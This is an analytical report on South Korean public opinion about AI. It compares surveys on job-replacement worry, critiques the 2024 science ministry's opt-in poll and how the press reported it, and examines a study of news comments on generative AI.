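| Hankook Research, July–August 2024 | 1,000 workers | Have you worried about falling behind through weak use of AI? | None | 78% at least once |

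The ten-country survey included people without work and the November 2023 survey did not, but this explains little of the gap between their results of 35.5% and 78%. Among employed Koreans in the ten-country survey, 36.2% agreed, almost the same as the total.

The answer scale matters more. Among those employed Koreans, 29.6% disagreed and 32.3% chose "neither agree nor disagree", an answer that Hankook Research did not offer. If people in the middle had split in the same way as everyone else, agreement would have been

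36.2 / (36.2 + 29.6) ≈ 55%.

The same calculation for Hankook Research, leaving out the few who were unsure, gives 78 / (78 + 20) ≈ 80%. The gap shrinks from about 42 points to 25. The middle answer therefore explains much of the gap but cannot explain all of it, because even if every employed person who chose it had agreed, the total would have been 68.5%, still well below 78%.

The rest probably comes mostly from the statements people were asked to agree with. Hankook Research asked only whether replacement was possible. The ten-country survey asked about a concern, which requires people to think the outcome likely enough to bother them. The time horizon explains little, since both questions referred to the future without naming a year. Respondents could still imagine quite different periods, and a 60-year-old worker may think only of the few years before retirement.

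Whether a question asked about the respondent's own job or jobs in general does not explain the spread either. In November 2023 the general statement drew more agreement than the personal question, yet The Poll's general question gave a much lower figure than either. The Poll let respondents predict an increase in jobs, and 74% of those who expected a change expected a decrease. It also asked about the number of jobs, so a respondent could expect AI to take their own job and still expect more jobs overall, without contradiction.

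In the October 2025 survey for Gapjil 119, 48.2% expected replacement by AI. That is 30 points below Hankook Research's result two years earlier, but the earlier figure counted people who thought replacement was possible, which is a weaker claim than expecting it. The difference is therefore not evidence that workers had become calmer. KISDI's 60.9% for concern about job replacement in 2024 and The Poll's 59.3% are close, but they are just as unsuitable for identifying a trend. Comparisons are sound within a single survey, whether between countries, between groups of workers, or between Hankook Research's two questions of November 2023, which the same people answered at the same time.

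### Age, education and occupation

Younger workers worry more, though the size of the difference depends on the measure. In November 2023, 한국리서치 found that between 73% and 81% of workers in each age group thought AI might replace their job, with no clear pattern by age. The share giving the strongest answer was 46% to 48% in each group under 50, 38% among workers in their fifties and 31% among those aged 60 and over. In the ten-country survey, 40.9% of Koreans aged 18 to 34 feared that their skills would become obsolete, compared with 31.5% of those aged 55 and over.

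This is the opposite of the pattern for general fear in June 2025, when people under 30 were the least afraid of AI. Young people may find AI less frightening but still have more to lose from it because most of their careers are ahead of them.

Unemployed people looking for work were the most worried group in the ten-country survey, with 50.0% concerned about their skills. Only 95 were surveyed, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gap between them and employed people. Job insecurity made no visible difference in November 2023, when 80% of temporary employees thought AI might replace them, compared with 78% of both regular employees and the self-employed.

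University-educated workers were more worried in both of Hankook Research's surveys. In November 2023, 47% of workers who had been to university gave the strongest answer about their own job, compared with 32% of those who had not. In 2024, 82% of the university-educated group had worried about falling behind, compared with 68% of the other group. Education hardly mattered in the ten-country survey. Three quarters of that survey's Korean respondents had a degree, and YouGov could not set quotas for education in Korea, but the weak effect of education suggests that the overall result would probably have been similar with a more typical sample.

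By occupation, the November 2023 results were as follows:

| Occupation | Number of workers | Think AI might replace their job | Gave the strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and services | 89 | 82% | 49% |
| Office, management and professional | 238 | 81% | 45% |
| Self-employed | 91 | 79% | 38% |
| Production, skilled trades and manual work | 92 | 71% | 34% |

Three of the four groups had about 90 people each, so small differences between groups are not meaningful. The 10-point gap between office and production workers is about as large as chance alone could produce.

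### People who use AI at work

If worry came from unfamiliarity, people who work with AI should worry less. In the 2024 survey they worried more:

| Use of AI at work | Worry often or from time to time | Have worried at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more times a week | 51% | 91% |
| Once or twice a week | 47% | 91% |
| Twice a month or less | 42% | 90% |
| Tried it once or twice | 29% | 65% |
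| Do not use it | 26% | 70% |

Non-users were not the most anxious group, even though the question was about weak use of AI. Many of them probably saw no need for it. Only 20% of non-users thought their own work was related to AI, compared with 69% of the most frequent users, and people whose work was related to AI worried more (90% against 71%). The kind of work people do may therefore explain both their use of AI and their worry. Worry may also lead people to start using AI, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show which came first.

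한국리서치 asked 256 employees who used AI on their own initiative about their thoughts while using it. Of these, 58% had thought that their work would look replaceable by AI if others knew, and 53% had not wanted colleagues or bosses to know. Surveys of employees may therefore undercount AI use at work, at least where respondents doubt that their answers are confidential.

Among 403 people who used AI regularly in their jobs, 64% agreed that it had saved wages or other costs by doing tasks that people were previously hired to do, and 67% said they could now solve problems that they used to take to senior colleagues or others in their field. These are users' own impressions, and the questions again offered no middle answer. The answers also concern tasks, and a company can save money on tasks without dismissing anyone.

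### Worry and the labour market

The policy paper *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, by 장지연, estimates that generative AI could automate the work of 9.8% of employed Koreans and help 15.9% do theirs. The first figure is about an eighth of the 78% of workers who told Hankook Research that AI might do their jobs. The gap doesn't mean the workers are wrong, because the estimate covers only generative AI, while the survey asked about any AI at any time in the future. A warehouse worker, for example, might reasonably have been thinking of robots.

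Koreans encounter AI at work unusually often. 장지연 cites OECD figures showing that 28% of Korean companies with ten or more employees had adopted AI, the highest rate among the organisation's mostly rich member countries. The paper also reports that 51.8% of Korean workers had used generative AI for work, about twice the American share of 26.5%. These rates make the worry about losing jobs easier to understand, but they do not measure how many people have lost jobs.

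According to a forecast in The Korea Times' *AI expected to heavily cut jobs in sales, manufacturing over next decade*, sales and manufacturing would lose jobs between 2024 and 2034, while health care and highly skilled technical work would grow. Sales and service workers were among the most worried in November 2023, which fits the forecast. Production workers were the least worried, though manufacturing is also expected to shrink, perhaps because they are used to automation. Shin and colleagues cite a figure of 932 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in Korea in 2020, the highest density in the world. Workers who have kept their jobs beside those robots may not see AI as a new kind of threat.

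## Regulation or innovation: the 2024 government survey and the press

On 7 August 2024, while the National Assembly was debating a general law on AI, the science ministry published an opinion survey. According to 매일경제, 765 people answered it online between 12 June and 12 July. Of these, 57.3% thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its risks, 19.1% thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 23.7% thought the two were about equal. The ministry also reported that 55% considered innovation more important than regulation. This result supported the government's preference for light regulation, so it matters who the respondents were and what options the survey gave them.

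### Who answered the ministry

The respondents probably selected themselves, because the survey was almost certainly an open vote on the ministry's "Digital Public Forum" website. The ministry announced the vote on 11 June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Safe AI Policy Idea Contest"*. Voting was to start the next day and cover the opportunities and threats of AI, the direction of regulation for safe and trustworthy AI, and the government's priorities. The survey also started that day, and its results cover the same subjects. Only the closing dates differ. The ministry had planned to keep the vote open until 31 July.

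The website also hosted a contest for AI policy ideas, with small cash prizes, so anyone who found the vote was likely to have some interest in AI policy already. A margin of error would not be meaningful for an opt-in survey like this one.

Men made up 55.7% of the respondents, which looks like an obvious flaw but hardly matters. Hankook Research's target for men in November 2023 was 49.5%, a difference of 6.2 points. Even if men had been 20 points more likely than women to put innovation first, correcting the balance would have changed the result by only

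0.062 × 20 ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The larger uncertainty is how visitors to a ministry's policy forum differ from the general public. Such a forum can attract both AI enthusiasts and people with a grievance against AI, so even the direction of the bias is unclear.

### "About 60 percent of Koreans"

The Korea Times (2024) reported that "about 60 percent of Koreans" expected more potential benefits than dangers from AI, and 매일경제 put "six out of 10 Koreans" in its headline. A month later, Nam (2024), in *Nearly 60% of Koreans see AI's benefits outweighing risks*, attributed the view to 57% of "South Korean nationals". Rounding 57.3% up to 60% was a minor inaccuracy, but the evidence did not justify the larger step of generalizing from 765 volunteers to all South Koreans. All three reports gave the number of respondents, but none explained how the ministry had found them.

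The newspapers' headline claim may well be true, but two other surveys support it better than the ministry's does. In a Hankook Research poll conducted in the same weeks, 66% of respondents thought AI was having a positive effect on society. In an Ipsos survey a year earlier, 66% of Koreans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Neither sample was perfect, but both pollsters at least tried to match the population.

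### What "innovation first" leaves out

The three newspapers describe the question on regulation slightly differently. 매일경제 presents it as a plain comparison of innovation and regulation. The Korea Times and Nam both add that it concerned the safe development of AI, which fits the ministry's description of the vote in June. This matters because a respondent could put innovation first in the belief that better technology makes AI safe, without wanting to trade safety for faster progress.

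None of the reports gives the share who put regulation first. By Nam's more exact figure, 55.2% chose innovation, so the other 44.8% may have chosen regulation, a balance of the two or no answer at all. The question on benefits and risks had a middle answer, so this one may have had one too. According to 매일경제, the 34.6% who "emphasized" laws and ethical standards were answering a separate question about the most important government policy, but Nam contrasts that figure with the 55.2% as if both came from one question. Someone could answer "innovation" to the first question and "laws and ethical standards" to the second, and the published totals do not show how many did.

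People can want both regulation and innovation. According to the press reports, the dangers respondents named most often were damage from malfunctions (18.5%) and from malicious use (18.3%). Technical work and compulsory testing can each reduce malfunctions, so a person who worries about them might reasonably want both. If asked only whether regulation or innovation is "more important", this person could give the same answer as someone who wants no rules at all.

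### A law among six measures

Hankook Research had taken a different approach in November 2023. It asked 1,000 adults what was most needed to prepare for a future in which AI is in common use, and offered six measures. 한국리서치 reported these answers:

| Measure most needed | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law regulating AI | 35% | 44% | 31% |
| Education about AI | 21% | 14% | 28% |
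| Discussion of AI problems through international bodies | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Further development of AI technology | 11% | 11% | 9% |
| More transparent AI research | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| More public debate about AI | 10% | 8% | 11% |

A law was about three times as popular as further development of the technology, which seems to contradict the ministry's result. But the word "prepare" suggests protection, just as "innovation" sounds more pleasant than "regulation". Respondents could also choose only one measure, so the 65% who chose something else were not voting against a law. When people had several policies to choose from, about a third picked legal rules in both surveys (35% here and 34.6% in the ministry's question on policy), though the lists and samples differed and the match may be a coincidence.

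Support for a law was 13 points higher among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points between groups of that size, so the difference is probably real. Under-30s had used AI most and trusted it least in expert work such as medicine and law. Their support for a law is more consistent with that distrust than with unfamiliarity with AI.

The company also asked whether Korean society was preparing well enough for the age of AI. Only 16% said yes, 61% said no and 23% did not know. The question gave "technology research" and "establishing norms" as examples of preparation, so respondents could have said no because they thought Korea was falling behind in research or because they thought it had too few safeguards. The result is therefore not clear evidence of demand for rules. According to the front page of 한국리서치's 2025 report, readiness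 for AI's potential risks was still insufficient.

People also disagreed about what a law should deal with. Among those under 30, 21% chose copyright and the authorship of AI-made work as the most urgent problem, compared with 4% of those aged 60 and over. The physical threat from AI was the choice of 7% of the younger group and 21% of the older. The most common choice overall was the replacement of human labour, which the AI Basic Act's main duties, on labelling and high-impact AI, do not address.

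International comparison gives some support to the ministry's picture. Cheong and Shin write in the English abstract of their ten-country article, *A Comparison of Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that South Koreans tend to be less concerned than others about the need to regulate new technologies. This is a relative measure, so most Koreans could still want regulation even if they were the least insistent on it of the ten nations.

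### Promotion and protection

Kang Do-hyun, then second vice minister at the science ministry, was the best-placed advocate of a light-touch law. In June 2024, Kang promised that the ministry would listen to the public and reflect its opinions in policy. On 16 July, four days after the survey closed, *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex* (Yoo, 2024) quoted Kang as saying that the planned act "is not a law for regulation" but one for promoting innovation. Kang said it would contain minimal regulation and nothing like the European Union's rules.

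Kang's economic argument was that Korea stood to gain more than most countries from an AI boom because it makes advanced chips, develops its own AI models and has a population quick to adopt new technology. Kang cited no survey in the interview, and the ministry published its results three weeks later. The 55% figure could support the ministry's existing position, but it cannot have been the reason for it.

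The privacy regulator drew the opposite lesson from its own poll of late 2024. It conducted the poll partly face to face and included questions on AI for the first time. Among adults, 76.1% considered AI's potential risks to personal data serious, and 72.1% thought it important for AI services to disclose how they process such data. Teenagers gave almost the same answers. Asia Business Daily reported "seven in ten", which is too low if it refers to the first question. Ko Eun-young, an official at the regulator, said the results would guide improvements to the law, technical support and stricter inspections.

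This sample was much better than the ministry's because interviewers could reach some people who would never answer a web survey. But the survey asked a narrower question, about how serious a risk was, and people can call a risk serious without wanting a new law against it. The 75.4% support for government intervention that KISDI found in 2025 comes closer to showing a demand for rules, although the question's wording was leading.

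Supporters of promotion could also point to people's behaviour, since only 55.4% of adults and 37.4% of teenagers told the privacy regulator that they read the consent terms when they hand over personal data. But the most common reason for not reading the terms was that they were long and hard to understand, so supporters of protection could fairly reply that these people may have even more reason to want a regulator to check the terms for them.

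The two camps were closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Kang accepted that users needed protection and described the government's position as balanced. The privacy regulator also surveyed organisations, and public institutions most wanted the development and spread of technology that protects personal data (65.7%). This was also the top choice among companies, though at only 25.2%. Such a policy promotes innovation in order to protect people's data, so it does not fit a choice between "innovation" and "regulation".

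After the Act took effect, the science ministry began to speak more of public worry. In August 2026 it was revising its national ethical principles for AI, which have no legal force. Choi Woo-seok, the official in charge of AI safety and trust, said the public's concerns had to be eased first if the country was to use AI well, according to 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*. The ministry had received 116 written comments on its first draft and responded by making accountability a separate principle. Choi presented public worry as an obstacle to using AI, so promoting AI was still a goal.

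### The news and its commenters

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, studied press coverage of generative AI and the reader comments below it, rather than answers to a pollster's questions. They wanted to know whether the media "amplify" risks by turning technical problems into public concerns, and whether readers take up the same risks.

The researchers collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI, published by 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024 and carried by Naver, the country's largest news portal. They took up to ten comments from each article, ranked by likes minus dislikes. This produced 68,393 comments, an average of 1.2 per article, so most articles had two or fewer. Removing comments of three words or fewer left 46,662. They then split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences and used a language model to group the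 sentences by similarity of meaning, and did the same separately for the comments.

The six largest groups of sentences were about business: generative AI adoption by companies, robots, new products such as Microsoft's Copilot, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits, and share investment. Together they made up only about 12% of all sentences, so they do not show the full content of the coverage.

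Kim and Jung describe the comments as dominated by negative themes such as game regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news. Their own list of topics seems less negative, and many readers of business news about AI were evidently commenting on business. The largest topic was short selling, mainly of chipmakers' shares, followed by Apple and Samsung phones and then internet companies such as Naver and Kakao. Game regulation came fourth and cryptocurrency fifth.

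To compare risks directly, Kim and Jung took a list of 22 risks of generative AI from earlier research and measured how close each one was to the topics in the news and in the comments. They turned the text of each risk (A) and each topic (B) into a list of numbers, a vector, and calculated

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest scores were these:

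| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage (0.482) |

Kim and Jung conclude from this that the public stressed misuse and jobs while the press stressed cybersecurity and the disruption of industries, and that the press had only a limited influence on what readers worried about. The scores are too weak to support much of this. Kim and Jung say that similarity is generally considered meaningful only at 0.5 or above. Only two of the comment scores reach that level, and the labour market score is not one of them. Misuse ranks first among the comments, but the news scored higher on it. The term "misuse" is also easy to misread, because its definition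 covers plagiarism, cheating and unequal access to AI, but not fraud or deepfakes.

The average scores, which Kim and Jung themselves call not significant, raise a further doubt. They give an overall average of 0.280 for news articles, but the highest average for any single risk is 0.294 and the next highest is 0.257. With 22 risks, the overall average could then be at most

(0.294 + 21 × 0.257) / 22 ≈ 0.259.

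The figures are consistent only if they come from different sets of topics. In any case, the similarity scores measure vocabulary rather than alarm. A promotional article about a new security product would score high on cybersecurity without making anyone more afraid.

The finding of limited carry-over is plausible, since the leading topics in the comments are not simply those in the news. But Kim and Jung compared the news and the comments as wholes and did not test whether an article about a particular risk drew more comments about that risk, which would be a more direct test of influence.

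Kim and Jung's choice of Naver was reasonable for studying the news, because 69% of Korean users reach news through search engines and aggregators, against an average of 33% across 46 countries. It works less well for studying public opinion, because Naver's commenters are self-selected, the ranking by likes favours popular views, and every comment responds to a subject that an editor chose. Kim and Jung acknowledge this last problem and suggest adding X, Facebook and YouTube.

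One advantage of comments over questionnaires is that people can raise fears nobody asked them about. One reader called ChatGPT a coming man-made disaster and, with the film *Terminator* in mind, imagined machines keeping humans as servants. Kim and Jung's model grouped that comment with complaints about cryptocurrency losses.
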